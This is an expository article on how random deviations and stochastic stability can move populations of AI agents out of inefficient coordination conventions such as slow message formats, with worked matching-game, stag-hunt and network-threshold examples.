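# Stochastic stability and deliberate randomisation as a way out of inefficient conventions among AI agents

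## Coordination games and inefficient conventions

An inefficient convention is a shared practice that leaves everyone who follows it worse off than another available practice would, and that lasts because nobody gains by dropping it alone. Suppose a group of software agents pass tasks to one another in a slow message format, although they could all switch to a faster one. An agent that switches alone sends messages its partners cannot read, so each agent keeps the slow format. Since the early 1990s, game theorists have studied what happens to such groups when their members occasionally act at random. Their results suggest that deliberately adding some randomness to the agents' choices may move the group to the better practice.

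The case is invented, but real protocols and message formats do differ in speed and token use. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of a Hop*, timed two sets of rules for communication between programs built on language models, the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A). Handing over a light request took 7 to 8 milliseconds under NLIP and 32 to 69 under the standard A2A software, depending on the machine. The gap nearly vanished when a language model had to do real work along the way, and it also shrank once the A2A software reused its connections. Du, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ProtocolBench*, processed a queue of 1,000 items under four protocols, which took from 40 to 55 minutes, though no protocol was best at every task. According to the survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), agents that received their roles and plans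 as compact pseudocode instead of ordinary prose used fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and were more accurate. This work compared the efficiency of the options but did not examine whether agents get stuck with the slower one.

### Best responses, equilibria and conventions

In a coordination game, agents can fit their actions together to everyone's benefit in more than one way, and each does best by acting in the way that fits what the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to dine together at either of two restaurants, Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not. An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others are doing, so if one diner is at Luigi's, the other's best response is Luigi's. Agents are in a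 Nash equilibrium when each is playing a best response to the rest, so that none can do better by changing alone. This game has two such equilibria, one with both diners at Luigi's and one with both at Fabio's. Each is also strict, meaning that a diner who changed alone would do worse.

A convention is a pattern of play in a coordination game that each agent follows because the others do. In the standard analysis, which the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1969, everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers that all conform provided at least all but one do. There must also be an alternative pattern for which the same would hold. In *The Economics of Convention*, Young (1996) describes conventions more briefly as "customary, expected and self-enforcing", and lists technical standards, money and the rules of the road as examples.

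Language models can settle on a convention even when they gain nothing by agreeing. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), Giordano De Marzo and colleagues had groups of agents choose between equally good options, and groups running some of the most capable models reached full agreement. ScienceAlert, reporting on this work, raised the concern that coding agents could keep choosing an inefficient function simply because the codebase is already full of it. This extrapolates from the experiment, which did not test how far agents would follow a majority at their own expense because no option was better than another.

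A population may also have no real chance of reaching some conventions that would be stable once reached. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes simulations by Flint and colleagues in which agents pick a name for an object, using word probabilities taken from language models. Above a certain population size, every population that reaches consensus settles on the same word, even in some cases where the other word would also have been a stable equilibrium. The models' preferences between words came from their training, and the agents amplified these preferences by influencing one another's memories.

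### Two games and their thresholds

Coordination games differ in how they respond to noise, as two small examples show. In the matching game, two agents each choose A or B. They get 3 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they mismatch. A can stand for the fast message format and B for the slow one. In the stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. They get 3 each if both hunt stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 2, because no one else is hunting hares.

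| Game | Agent's own action | Pay if the other plays A (or stag) | Pay if the other plays B (or hare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | A | 3 | 0 |
| Matching game | B | 0 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | Stag | 3 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Hare | 2 | 1.5 |

Each game has two strict equilibria in which both agents do the same thing. One of them is payoff-dominant, meaning it gives every agent at least as high a payoff as any other equilibrium, and some agent a higher one. In one game this is the equilibrium where both agents play A, and in the other it is the one where both hunt stag. If the agents could choose an equilibrium together, they would have no reason to disagree.

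In a population, though, an agent's partners may not all play the same way. Suppose each agent meets a partner drawn at random from the others, and let p be the share of the others who play A. The average payoff is then 3p from playing A and 2(1 − p) from playing B, so A is the better choice when more than 40% of the others play it. In the stag hunt, let p be the share of the others who hunt stag. The average payoff is then 3p from hunting stag and 2p + 1.5(1 − p), or 1.5 + 0.5p, from hunting hare, so stag is the better choice only when more than 60% of the others hunt it.

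In a symmetric two-action game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher expected payoff when the other agent is equally likely to take either action. In the matching game, that expected payoff is 1.5 for A and 1 for B, so the better convention is also risk-dominant. In the stag hunt, it is 1.5 for stag and 1.75 for hare, so the worse convention is risk-dominant.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced risk dominance, defined it in terms of what an agent loses by leaving each equilibrium while its partner stays. An agent loses 3 by leaving A and 2 by leaving B. In the stag hunt, a hunter loses only 1 by leaving the stag, because hares are still worth 2, but loses all 1.5 by leaving the hare. Each threshold is the loss from leaving the worse convention divided by the sum of the two losses, which gives 2/5 for the game with A and B and 1.5/2.5 for the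 stag hunt.

In the matching game, a population moves from B to A once more than 40% of the agents switch to A, and it moves back only if more than 60% switch to B. The thresholds are reversed in the stag hunt, where moving from hare to stag takes more than 60% of the agents and a population that has reached stag falls back to hare when just over 40% stop hunting it.

Games called stag hunts differ in which convention, if either, risk-dominates. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two stag hunters get 2 each and a hare hunter gets 1 whatever the other does. Hunting stag is the best response when the other player hunts stag with probability above one half, so neither convention strictly risk-dominates the other. In *Learning*, lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Yildiz gives stag hunters 3 each and a hare hunter 2 whatever the other does. This raises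 the threshold to two thirds, so hunting hare risk-dominates.

There is some dispute over whether hunting hare is a convention. The philosopher Seumas Miller pointed out that it fails Lewis's test, since a hare hunter does not prefer that the other hunt hare as well. With the payoffs in the table, the hare hunter would prefer that the other hunt stag, since it gets 2 opposite a stag hunter and 1.5 opposite another hare hunter. Miller took this as a reason to doubt Lewis's demand that every convention have a rival convention. The objection does not affect the problem of getting stuck. The best response to hare is hare, so each hunter keeps hunting hare because the others do, and this is enough to keep the population there.

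The threshold also depends on the payoff for a mismatch, which matters in practice for message formats. Du and colleagues describe adapters that translate between protocols when the two ends of a link use different ones. Suppose translation gives each agent 1 instead of 0 for a mismatch in the matching game. A is then the better choice once more than a third of the others use it, down from 40%. If translation were good enough to raise the mismatch payoff to 2, the same as the slow convention's, an agent could switch alone at no loss. The trap therefore exists only when a mismatch gives less than the slow convention.

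### Why best response cannot get out

If 101 agents in the matching game all play B, each faces 100 others who play B, so it earns 2 by keeping B and would earn 0 by switching to A. Every agent therefore keeps B, however often the agents reconsider and whether they do so one at a time or all together. Knowing that everyone would earn 3 under A does not change this, because an agent that switches alone still earns 0. Switching becomes worthwhile only when at least 41 of the 100 others play A. With 41, A yields 1.23 and B yields 1.18. In a stag hunt of the same size, the threshold is 61.

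A potential function can represent the trap. It is a single function of everyone's actions that changes by exactly what an agent gains or loses when that agent alone switches. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) uses a slightly more general condition, in which each agent's change in payoff equals the change in the function multiplied by a positive weight specific to that agent. When all the weights are 1, the potential is exact.

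For two agents in the matching game, the potential is 3 when both play A, 2 when both play B and 0 when they mismatch. These values equal each agent's payoff, but in the stag hunt the potential and the payoffs differ. Suppose the potential is again 0 at a mismatch, where one agent hunts stag and the other hunts hare. The hare hunter would gain 3 − 2 = 1 by switching to stag, so the potential is 1 when both hunt stag. The stag hunter would gain 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 by switching to hare, so the potential is 1.5 when both hunt hare. The potential is therefore higher at the convention that pays less, because it measures how much an agent loses by being the only one to leave a convention, rather than how well off agents are in it.

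When agents revise one at a time and switch only to a better-paying action, every switch raises the potential. The population stops changing when no single switch would raise the potential further, even if the potential is higher elsewhere. In a large population where a share p plays A, the average potential per pair is 3p² + 2(1 − p)². This is 2 when everyone plays B, falls to a minimum of 1.2 at the 40% threshold, and rises to 3 when everyone plays A. In the stag hunt, the same calculation gives 1.5 when everyone hunts hare, a minimum of 0.6 when 60% hunt stag, and 1 when everyone hunts stag. Best response never lowers the potential, so it cannot move the population from one convention to the other in either game.

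The proposal examined here is that agents sometimes choose, at random, an action that is not their best response. Eventually, enough of them may deviate in the same period to carry the population past the threshold, after which the remaining agents switch because the new action is now their best response. AI agents have many sources of such deviations. A learning agent explores by deliberately trying actions that do not currently look best. A language model picks each next token partly by chance, to a degree controlled by a setting called the sampling temperature. A negotiating agent can randomise its offers.

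In Yildiz's version of the model, each agent independently "mutates" with some small probability and then plays either action with equal chance. If that probability is 10%, about five agents in a hundred will play A in a typical period of an all-B population, far fewer than the 41 needed to escape. Escape therefore requires unusually many agents to play A at once, which can still happen given enough time. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed how to compute which convention is stochastically stable, meaning that the share of time the population spends in it over the long run stays positive as the rate of random deviations goes to zero.

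The deviations continue after the population reaches the better convention, where they cause mismatches and may eventually return the population to the worse one. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that exploration can raise learning agents' payoffs by any factor in some games and cut them by any factor in others.

### Three kinds of randomisation

"Randomisation" covers devices that have little in common except their use of chance. The proposal just described relies on independent noise, meaning that each agent's chance of deviating does not depend on whether others deviate. The population moves only if enough agents happen to deviate at the same time.

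Flipping a coin to break a tie is a different kind of randomisation, because it applies only when the options are equally good. If two diners miss each other and each goes next time to the restaurant the other chose, they will miss each other again. Neither restaurant is better, so they lose nothing by tossing a coin to decide who stays put, and the toss solves the problem. In the matching game, A and B have the same expected payoff when exactly 40% of the others play A, so a coin could settle the choice there. But when everyone else plays B, B yields 2 and A yields 0, so an agent that flips coins only between equal options will never flip one.

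The remaining device is a random signal that all the agents see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows its value with a variant of the dinner problem in which one diner prefers Luigi's and the other Fabio's. Each gets 2 for meeting at their favourite, 1 for meeting at the other restaurant and 0 for not meeting. If they randomise separately, each going to their favourite with probability two thirds, neither can gain by changing only their own odds, but they meet four times in nine and average 2/3 each. If they watch the same coin toss and both go to Luigi's on heads and Fabio's on tails, they always meet and average 3/2 each. The economist Robert Aumann called this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium, and traffic lights are an everyday example.

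A shared signal could also move the population that is stuck on B to A. If every agent expects the others to switch when the signal comes, switching is each agent's best response, and the whole population switches at once without relying on chance deviations to reach the threshold. This requires that all the agents see the signal and already agree on what it means. Independent noise requires neither, which makes it attractive for agents that different companies build and run. But its deviations are uncoordinated, and nearly all of them fall short of the threshold. In the all-B population, each such deviation turns a match worth 2 to both agents into a mismatch worth nothing to either.

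## Stochastic stability: which convention survives rare mistakes

Random mistakes move a population back and forth between conventions, so its long-run share of time at each one depends on how long it stays there before switching. If leaving convention A takes more mistakes than leaving convention B, the population stays at A longer on average, and the difference grows as mistakes become rarer. In the limit, as the mistake rate approaches zero, the population spends all of its time at A. The theory of stochastic stability formalises this idea.

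### One long-run distribution for each mistake rate

Suppose 11 agents play the matching game repeatedly. In each period, every agent looks at the previous period's shares of A and B in the whole group, including itself. With probability 1 − ε it plays the best response to those shares, and with probability ε it tosses a fair coin to pick A or B. The coin picks the best response half the time, so an agent makes a mistake with probability ε/2.

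The state of the group is the number of agents playing A, from 0 to 11. The probability of moving to each state next period depends only on the current state, so the process is a Markov chain. A stationary distribution assigns each state a probability, and these probabilities stay the same after another period of play.

Without mistakes, the group's starting point determines which convention it settles on. If four or fewer agents play A, everyone plays B from the next period on, and if five or more play A, everyone plays A. The chain therefore has many stationary distributions, which are all the probability on everyone playing B, all of it on everyone playing A, and any mixture of the two.

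When ε is positive, any number of agents may err in the same period, so the group can move from any state to any other. A finite Markov chain with this property has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the share of time the group spends in each state over the long run, wherever it started.

There is therefore one such distribution for each value of ε, and the stochastically stable states are those whose probability stays above zero in the limit as ε goes to zero. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, showed that the distributions approach a limit, which is a stationary distribution of the chain without mistakes. Adding rare mistakes therefore only affects how the process divides its long-run time among the resting points it already had under best response, and usually it spends all of that time at one of them.

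For the 11 agents, the long-run share of time on each side of the threshold is easy to compute because everyone revises together. When B is the best response, the group crosses to A's side only if at least five agents err at once, and crossing back takes at least seven simultaneous errors. Over the long run the group crosses equally often in each direction, so the ratio of time on A's side to time on B's side equals the chance of five or more errors divided by the chance of seven or more. This ratio is about 120 when ε is 0.2, about 519 when ε is 0.1 and more than 55,000 when ε is 0.01.

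### Origins of the concept

Foster and Young (1990) introduced stochastic stability in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a paper in a biology journal. They argued that the evolutionarily stable strategy, a standard tool for studying natural selection, does not capture long-run stability in a system subject to random effects, because a population that recovers from one small disturbance may still move to a different state if the disturbances continue. They defined stability for a process with continuing noise and showed that it differs both from evolutionary stability and from the usual notion of an attractor, a set of states towards which a system without noise moves.

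Foster and Young added noise to the population as a whole. In 1993, as Blume recounts, separate papers by Peyton Young and by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob added it to the decisions of individual agents. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, agents respond to the current shares in the population, as the 11 agents above do. In Young's model, each agent has only incomplete information about what others did in the past. Both models favour the risk-dominant equilibrium in coordination games with two players and two actions.

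Game theorists had already used small mistakes to rule out equilibria that seemed unreasonable. Blume points out that players in those models only reasoned about mistakes as possibilities. In the newer models, agents actually make mistakes, and these change the population's behaviour.

### Counting the mistakes

The resistance of a transition measures how quickly it becomes unlikely as mistakes become rare. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) defines a transition as having resistance R if its probability shrinks in proportion to ε to the power R. A transition that agents make by best response alone has resistance 0, and an impossible one has infinite resistance.

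When every mistake is equally likely, resistance is the number of mistakes needed to push the group past the threshold, after which best response completes the change and adds no resistance. There are 462 ways to choose the five agents who err when the group leaves B, so for small ε the probability of crossing to A is about 462 × (ε/2)⁵. Crossing back takes seven mistakes and has a probability of about 330 × (ε/2)⁷. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 5.6/ε², so each tenfold cut in ε multiplies A's advantage by about a hundred.

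| Game | Change of convention | Share that must deviate | Mistakes needed among 11 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | B to A | More than 40% (4.4 agents) | 5 |
| Matching game | A to B | More than 60% (6.6 agents) | 7 |
| Stag hunt | Hare to stag | More than 60% (6.6 agents) | 7 |
| Stag hunt | Stag to hare | More than 40% (4.4 agents) | 5 |

In the long run, rare mistakes therefore select A, the better convention, in the matching game, but hare, the worse convention, in the stag hunt. With ε at 0.1, the hunters spend about 519 times as long on the hare side of their threshold as on the stag side.

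The mistakes do not all have to happen in the same period. In the model of Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, agents sometimes repeat their last action without reconsidering it, so an agent that has switched by mistake may stay switched while others make mistakes in later periods. This makes crossings more likely, but the numbers of mistakes needed are still five and seven, because below the threshold only a mistake can add another agent to A.

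Group size can matter, however. With three agents in the matching game, two must switch to A to reach the 40% threshold, and two must switch to B to reach the 60% threshold. The resistances are equal, so both conventions are stochastically stable and the group spends half its time on each side whatever the mistake rate. With 101 agents, leaving B takes 41 mistakes and leaving A takes 61. Young showed that, apart from exact ties in the payoffs, a coordination game in this model has only one stochastically stable convention once the population is large enough. A larger population favours that convention more strongly, but also makes every switch between conventions rarer.

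### Rooted trees

With three or more conventions, comparing pairs is not enough, because a population may move from one convention to another through a third. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young proved a general theorem that accounts for all these routes, using methods that Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell had developed for randomly disturbed systems.

To apply this method to a game in which best response always ends at some convention, one first finds the lowest resistance of getting from each convention to each other one. One then picks a convention as the root and draws arrows between conventions so that each of the others has exactly one arrow leading out of it, and following the arrows always leads to the root. The resistance of this rooted tree is the sum of the resistances of its arrows. Usually several trees have the same root, and only the one with the lowest resistance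 counts. One repeats this for every possible root. The stochastically stable convention is the root of the tree with the lowest resistance overall, and if several roots tie, all of them are stochastically stable.

The theorem follows from a general formula for finite Markov chains, in which a state's long-run weight is proportional to a sum over all the trees rooted at it. Each tree contributes the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows. Each probability shrinks like ε raised to the transition's resistance, so each product shrinks like ε raised to the tree's total resistance. As ε goes to zero, the tree with the smallest total resistance outweighs all the others.

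In the matching game, only one tree is rooted at each convention. The tree rooted at A is the arrow from B to A, with resistance 5, and the tree rooted at B is the arrow from A to B, with resistance 7. A is stochastically stable because its tree has the lower resistance.

Young's 1996 paper considers three possible conventions for who controls property in a marriage. Men and women form separate populations, and a couple must propose the same arrangement or both get nothing. If one spouse controls all the property, that spouse gets 5 and the other gets 1. If they share control, each gets 3. No arrangement is better for both spouses than another.

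Resistance here is the share of one sex that must deviate before the other sex wants to follow. Suppose that men own everything and that a share p of the men propose, by mistake, that women own everything. A woman who proposes the same can expect 5p, and one who keeps the old arrangement can expect 1 − p, so women switch once p exceeds 1/6. If the men propose joint ownership instead, women switch once 3p exceeds 1 − p, which means p must exceed 1/4. For a move from joint ownership to either of the other arrangements, more than 3/8 of one sex must deviate, because people who already get 3 have less reason to change.

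The lowest-resistance tree rooted at joint ownership goes from ownership by one sex to ownership by the other and then to joint ownership, with a total resistance of 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12. Using the two direct arrows instead would give 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The lowest-resistance tree rooted at either kind of sole ownership has a total of 3/8 + 1/6 = 13/24, so joint ownership is stochastically stable. Young's explanation is that arrangements that leave one side badly off are easy to dislodge, because a few deviations are enough to make that side try something else.

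Young found that the tree method and risk dominance essentially agree in games with two players who have two actions each, but can select different conventions in larger games.

### The logit rule and the potential function

So far, the probability of a mistake has not depended on how much payoff the agent loses by making it. Under the logit rule, mistakes that lose more payoff are less likely. An agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × payoff), where β is 1 divided by the noise level. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) explains that the rule approaches best response when β is very large and a random choice among all the actions when β is near zero. When everyone else plays B, an agent gets 0 from A and 2 from B, so it picks A about 12% of the time at a noise level of 1 and about 1.8% of the time at 0.5.

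Blume brought this rule into the study of populations in 1993, although its history in psychology and economics goes back to the 1920s. In Blume's model, each agent gets chances to revise at random moments, so two agents never revise at the same instant. Later writers call the logit rule with one-at-a-time revision "log-linear learning".

If the game has a potential function, the long-run probability of each state under log-linear learning is proportional to exp(β × potential), where a state now specifies every agent's action. The reason can be seen by comparing two states, x and y, that differ only in one agent's action. That agent is equally likely to get the next turn in either state, and its logit probabilities have the same denominator in both because the other agents' actions are the same. The chance of moving from x to y, divided by the chance of moving back, is therefore exp(β × the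 agent's gain from the move), and that gain equals the change in the potential. If every state has weight exp(β × potential), the flow of probability from x to y equals the flow back. This holds for every such pair of states, so the weights don't change.

This formula covers any noise level, whereas the tree theorem covers only the limit. For two agents, the potentials from the previous section are 3 and 2 for the conventions in the matching game, 1 and 1.5 for stag and hare, and 0 for a mismatch. The formula then gives these long-run shares of time:

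| Noise level | Matching game: both A | Both B | Mismatch | Stag hunt: both stag | Both hare | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.1% | 25.1% | 6.8% | 29.5% | 48.7% | 21.7% |
| 0.5 | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.4% | 25.1% | 68.1% | 6.8% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 7.6% | 92.3% | 0.1% |

As the noise level falls, the agents come to spend most of their time in the state with the highest potential, whether or not it has the highest payoff. For the pair of hunters, less noise reduces the share of time they spend hunting stag together from 29.5% to 7.6%.

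More agents make the result more lopsided. If each of 11 agents plays against the ten others and receives the average payoff, the potential is 16.5 when all play A and 11 when all play B. At a noise level of 1, everyone plays A about 245 times as often as everyone plays B, compared with 2.7 times for two agents. In the stag hunt, everyone hunts hare about 16 times as often as everyone hunts stag.

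Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that a mistake under the logit rule adds to resistance the payoff the agent gives up by making it, whereas every mistake adds 1 when all mistakes are equally likely. With 11 agents in the matching game, the first to leave B gives up 2, the next three give up 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the fifth gives up nothing, so the resistance from B to A is 5. The resistance from A to B is 3 + 2.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5, or 10.5. The difference of 5.5 is the difference in potential between the two conventions. In the stag hunt, the resistance to leaving hare is 5.25 and the resistance to leaving stag is 2.5. The logit rule and equally likely mistakes select the same conventions in these two games, although other patterns of error can select different ones.

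Zhang and colleagues extended the result to games that unfold over several steps. Their agents learn to estimate what each action will eventually earn and apply log-linear learning to these estimates as if they were immediate payoffs. If the longer game also has a potential function, the agents' long-run behaviour again maximises it as noise vanishes.

### Vanishing noise, infinite time and efficiency

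Stochastic stability describes behaviour in the limit as ε approaches zero, but in any real population ε is positive. When ε is 0.1, the 11 agents in the matching game spend 99.8% of periods on A's side of the threshold. But each agent still errs 5% of the time, so all 11 play A in only about 57% of those periods.

The definition also takes the number of periods to infinity before taking the mistake rate ε to zero, and this order affects the result. Suppose the group starts at B and has a fixed deadline, say a million periods. As ε goes to zero, the chance that the group leaves B before the deadline also goes to zero. A is selected only if ε stays fixed while the number of periods grows without bound. At a low mistake rate, B is metastable, meaning that the group stays there for a very long time before mistakes move it to A. A population could therefore remain at B for its whole working life,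 even though B is not stochastically stable.

The theory also does not rank conventions by how well off they leave everyone, although in some games the surviving conventions are efficient. Young's 1996 paper proves this for pure coordination games, in which agents get nothing when they mismatch. Efficient here means that no alternative is better for every group. The matching game is of this kind. The better convention would also survive if the payoff from a mismatch were some other amount m below 2, provided both agents got the same. An agent would then lose 3 − m by leaving A and 2 − m by leaving B, so A would always be harder to leave.

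In the stag hunt, rare mistakes instead select hare, because a hare hunter still gets 2 when the other player hunts stag, so switching from stag to hare loses only 1. If that payoff of 2 fell below 1.5, rare mistakes would select stag, even though the payoff never occurs when everyone follows a convention. If it stayed at 2, the payoff for hunting stag together would have to rise from 3 to more than 3.5 for stag to be selected. At 3.4, it would be more than twice what two hare hunters each get, but the players would still hunt hare nearly all the time.

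Message formats can have the same structure. Suppose that any agent can read the slow format B, but only agents that use the fast format A can read A. In a mismatch, the agent using B might still get 1.5 while the agent using A gets nothing. A lone agent now loses 1.5 by leaving A and 2 by leaving B, so a group of 11 needs seven mistakes to get from B to A and only five to get back. Everyone would still prefer A, but B would be stochastically stable because every agent can read it.

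## Why a network can stall short of full coordination

When every agent best-responds to the whole population, all of them end up using the same convention. Agents that deal with only a few partners can instead settle into a mixture of conventions. An agent that exchanges messages with four others only needs to match the format those four use, so a cluster of agents using A can persist among agents using B. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) points out that a coordination game between two players has only two equilibria in which each player picks a definite action, but the same game on a network may have others that divide the population into clusters.

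*Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) studied how these extra equilibria affect large populations, mostly on random networks. It found that full coordination is stochastically stable over a wide range of conditions in which best response does not reach it. Best response, and learning with a long memory, can stop at an equilibrium with low or medium coordination, and the number of such equilibria grows exponentially with the number of agents.

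### Thresholds and the potential

In Dall'Asta's model, each agent i either adopts a new practice (xᵢ = 1) or does not (xᵢ = 0). It has kᵢ neighbours, meaning the agents it deals with, and a threshold θᵢ. Its payoff is

uᵢ = xᵢ × (number of neighbours who adopt − θᵢkᵢ).

Agent i gets a payoff of 0 if it does not adopt. If it adopts, its payoff is the number of its neighbours who adopt minus θᵢkᵢ, where kᵢ is its total number of neighbours. Adopting is therefore its best response when the share of its neighbours who adopt is above θᵢ.

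The two running examples fit this model, with thresholds of 0.4 for the matching game and 0.6 for the stag hunt. An agent's gain is 5 times the model's payoff from adopting when it chooses A in the matching game, and 2.5 times that payoff when it chooses stag in the stag hunt. This scaling changes how much a given noise level matters but not the best responses.

Suppose that each of the N agents has K neighbours and the same threshold θ. Full coordination gives each agent K(1 − θ), so it is payoff-dominant whenever θ is below 1. It is risk-dominant only when θ is below 1/2, because adopting has an expected payoff of K(1/2 − θ) if each neighbour is equally likely to adopt or not.

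The potential function for this game is

V = (number of links between two adopters) − (sum of θᵢkᵢ over all adopters).

An agent that adopts next to m adopters adds m links to the first term and θᵢkᵢ to the second, so V changes by exactly what that agent gains. If nobody adopts, V is 0. If everyone adopts, the first term counts all NK/2 links in the network and the second adds up to NθK, so

V = NK/2 − NθK = NK(1/2 − θ).

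Full coordination therefore has a higher potential than no adoption exactly when θ is below 1/2.

Suppose every agent has K neighbours and the same threshold θ. If n agents adopt and b links run between adopters and non-adopters, the potential V equals nK(1/2 − θ) − b/2. When θ is below 1/2, full coordination has the highest potential, because the first term is largest when all N agents adopt, and b is then 0. Under the logit rule with one agent revising at a time, the long-run probability of a state is proportional to exp(βV), so full coordination is the only stochastically stable state. This result follows from algebra alone and holds however the links are arranged.

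### Why small clusters do not grow

When K = 4 and θ = 0.3, adopting subtracts 1.2 from an agent's payoff, so the agent gains overall only if at least two of its neighbours have adopted. In a network of 10,000 agents, full coordination has a potential of 8,000, but a population that starts with no adopters must pass through states with negative potential to reach it.

A single adopter has a potential of −1.2. If one of its neighbours also adopts, the pair has one link between them and pays two costs, for a potential of 1 − 2.4 = −1.4. As long as the cluster has the shape of a tree, which is a branching pattern without closed loops, n adopters have n − 1 links among them. The potential is then

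(n − 1) − 1.2n = −1 − 0.2n.

Each new member of such a cluster lowers the potential by 0.2, because its one adopting neighbour adds 1 and its own adoption subtracts 1.2. Under best response, that agent will not join, and the members at the tips of the branches will leave because they too have only one adopting neighbour each.

The cluster can persist only if it contains a closed loop. In a ring of adopters, each has two adopting neighbours and wants to continue. A ring of n agents has n links, so its potential is −0.2n. If no outsider is linked to more than one member of the ring, no outsider wants to join, and the ring and the non-adopters around it form a Nash equilibrium. Several rings that are far apart also form an equilibrium, which suggests how a large network can have so many poor equilibria. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (2023) explains that,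 in general, the agents choosing each action must form a "cohesive" set, in which every member has enough of its neighbours inside the set. Here an adopter needs at least two of its four neighbours to be adopters, and a non-adopter needs at least three of its four to be non-adopters.

A ring can grow if a chain of new adopters connects two of its members. A chain of m agents raises the potential by m + 1 through its new links and lowers it by 1.2m through adoption. The net change is 1 − 0.2m, which is positive for chains of up to four agents. If the gap is a single agent, that agent adopts by best response because it already has two adopting neighbours. If the gap is two agents, one must first adopt by mistake and lose 0.2, after which the other gains 0.8 by adopting.

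Short chains of this kind are rare in a random network. If each agent has four neighbours picked at random, the whole network contains on average about 4.5 triangles and ten rings of four, and these numbers do not increase with the size of the network. Starting from a typical agent among 10,000 and following links outwards, one reaches roughly a hundred agents before the first loop closes. A growing cluster therefore keeps losing potential until it is large enough to run into itself often. (On a grid, where every agent sits on several rings of four, a small patch is enough.)

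Dommers, den Hollander and colleagues (2016), in *Metastability for Glauber dynamics on random graphs*, reached a similar conclusion about a model of magnetism in which each point on a network is "up" or "down" and tends to align with its neighbours. They found that, under a technical assumption and for vanishing noise, the number of up points in the critical cluster, which sets off the change to all up, is proportional to the size of the network. This is because these random networks are expanders, meaning that any group of up to half the points has a number of links to the outside proportional to the group's size. A growing cluster therefore always has a long boundary.

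### What happens as the threshold rises

The threshold determines whether a small cluster gains or loses by growing. When each agent has four neighbours and thresholds are equal, the formulas above give the following values.

| Threshold | Adopting neighbours needed | Potential of a tree-shaped cluster of n adopters | Potential per agent under full coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | −1 + 0.2n | 1.2 |
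| 0.3 | 2 | −1 − 0.2n | 0.8 |
| 0.4 (matching game) | 2 | −1 − 0.6n | 0.4 |
| 0.55 | 3 | −1 − 1.2n | −0.2 |
| 0.6 (stag hunt) | 3 | −1 − 1.4n | −0.4 |

At a threshold of 0.2, an agent needs only one adopting neighbour to adopt, so a single mistake can spread through the entire network by best response. Such a cascade is possible when the threshold is below 1/K, where K is the number of neighbours each agent has. Here 1/K is 0.25. Above 0.25, tree-shaped clusters of adopters lose potential as they grow, and the state without adopters becomes metastable. At 0.5, the two uniform states have the same potential, and above 0.5 the state without adopters is favoured in the long run.

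The matching game is harder to escape than the example at 0.3, because a chain of m agents that leaves a cluster and returns to it changes the potential by 1 − 0.6m, which is positive only when m = 1.

Dall'Asta also considered populations in which thresholds vary from agent to agent, and in these a further regime appears as the mean threshold rises. Cascades stop, mainly because there are so many poor equilibria, although the population does not yet face a deep valley in the potential. Agents with low thresholds follow a single neighbour, so a cluster can grow easily through them, but it halts wherever it meets agents with high thresholds, which can happen in very many places. Noise that dislodges the population from one of these equilibria will usually take it to another that is about as poor, since the poor ones vastly outnumber the good ones. At higher mean thresholds, the population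 becomes truly metastable and must cross a valley to improve at all. When the thresholds are all equal, the regime of many shallow traps is missing and metastability begins at 1/K.

The two obstacles pose different problems for someone choosing how much noise to add. Escaping a shallow trap takes many disturbances, though each can be small, while crossing a valley requires a large number of agents to deviate against their own interest at about the same time.

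### Best response and the starting density

Dall'Asta's simplest process is best response. At a threshold of 0.3, if nobody adopts at the start, nobody adopts later. If a random share of the agents adopt at the start, the population reaches full coordination when that share is above a critical value and stops at a poor equilibrium when it is below.

A lower bound on this density is easy to derive for four neighbours and a threshold of 0.3. Suppose, to make spreading easier, that the starting adopters never drop out. Let s be their share, and let y be the probability that a given neighbour of an agent never adopts, leaving aside any influence from that agent itself. Such a neighbour must have started as a non-adopter, and at most one of its three other neighbours may ever adopt. This gives

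y = (1 − s)(3y² − 2y³).

One solution is y = 0, where everyone ends up adopting. Any other solution must satisfy (1 − s)(3y − 2y²) = 1. Since 3y − 2y² is never larger than 9/8, a second solution exists only if s is at most 1/9. Adoption therefore stalls when s is below about 11%, even with adopters who never give up.

Under best response, the starting adopters give up if fewer than two of their neighbours adopt. Most of them would do so at a density of 11%, so the critical density is probably a good deal higher. If every agent drew four new neighbours at random each time it revised, the population would tip at about 23%. Both figures are below the 30% needed if every agent responded to the average of the whole group, because on a network some agents have two adopting neighbours by chance. A planner who chose the starting adopters by their position could tip the population with fewer.

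Random deviations at a modest rate stay well below these densities. If 5% of agents deviate in a typical round, an agent has two or more deviating neighbours only about 1.4% of the time, and most deviators switch back at their next turn.

### Lowering the noise gradually

Dall'Asta also let agents revise by the logit rule while gradually lowering the noise. Physicists and engineers call this procedure simulated annealing and use it to search for the best state of a complicated system. The outcome here depends heavily on whether the noise starts high or is low from the beginning.

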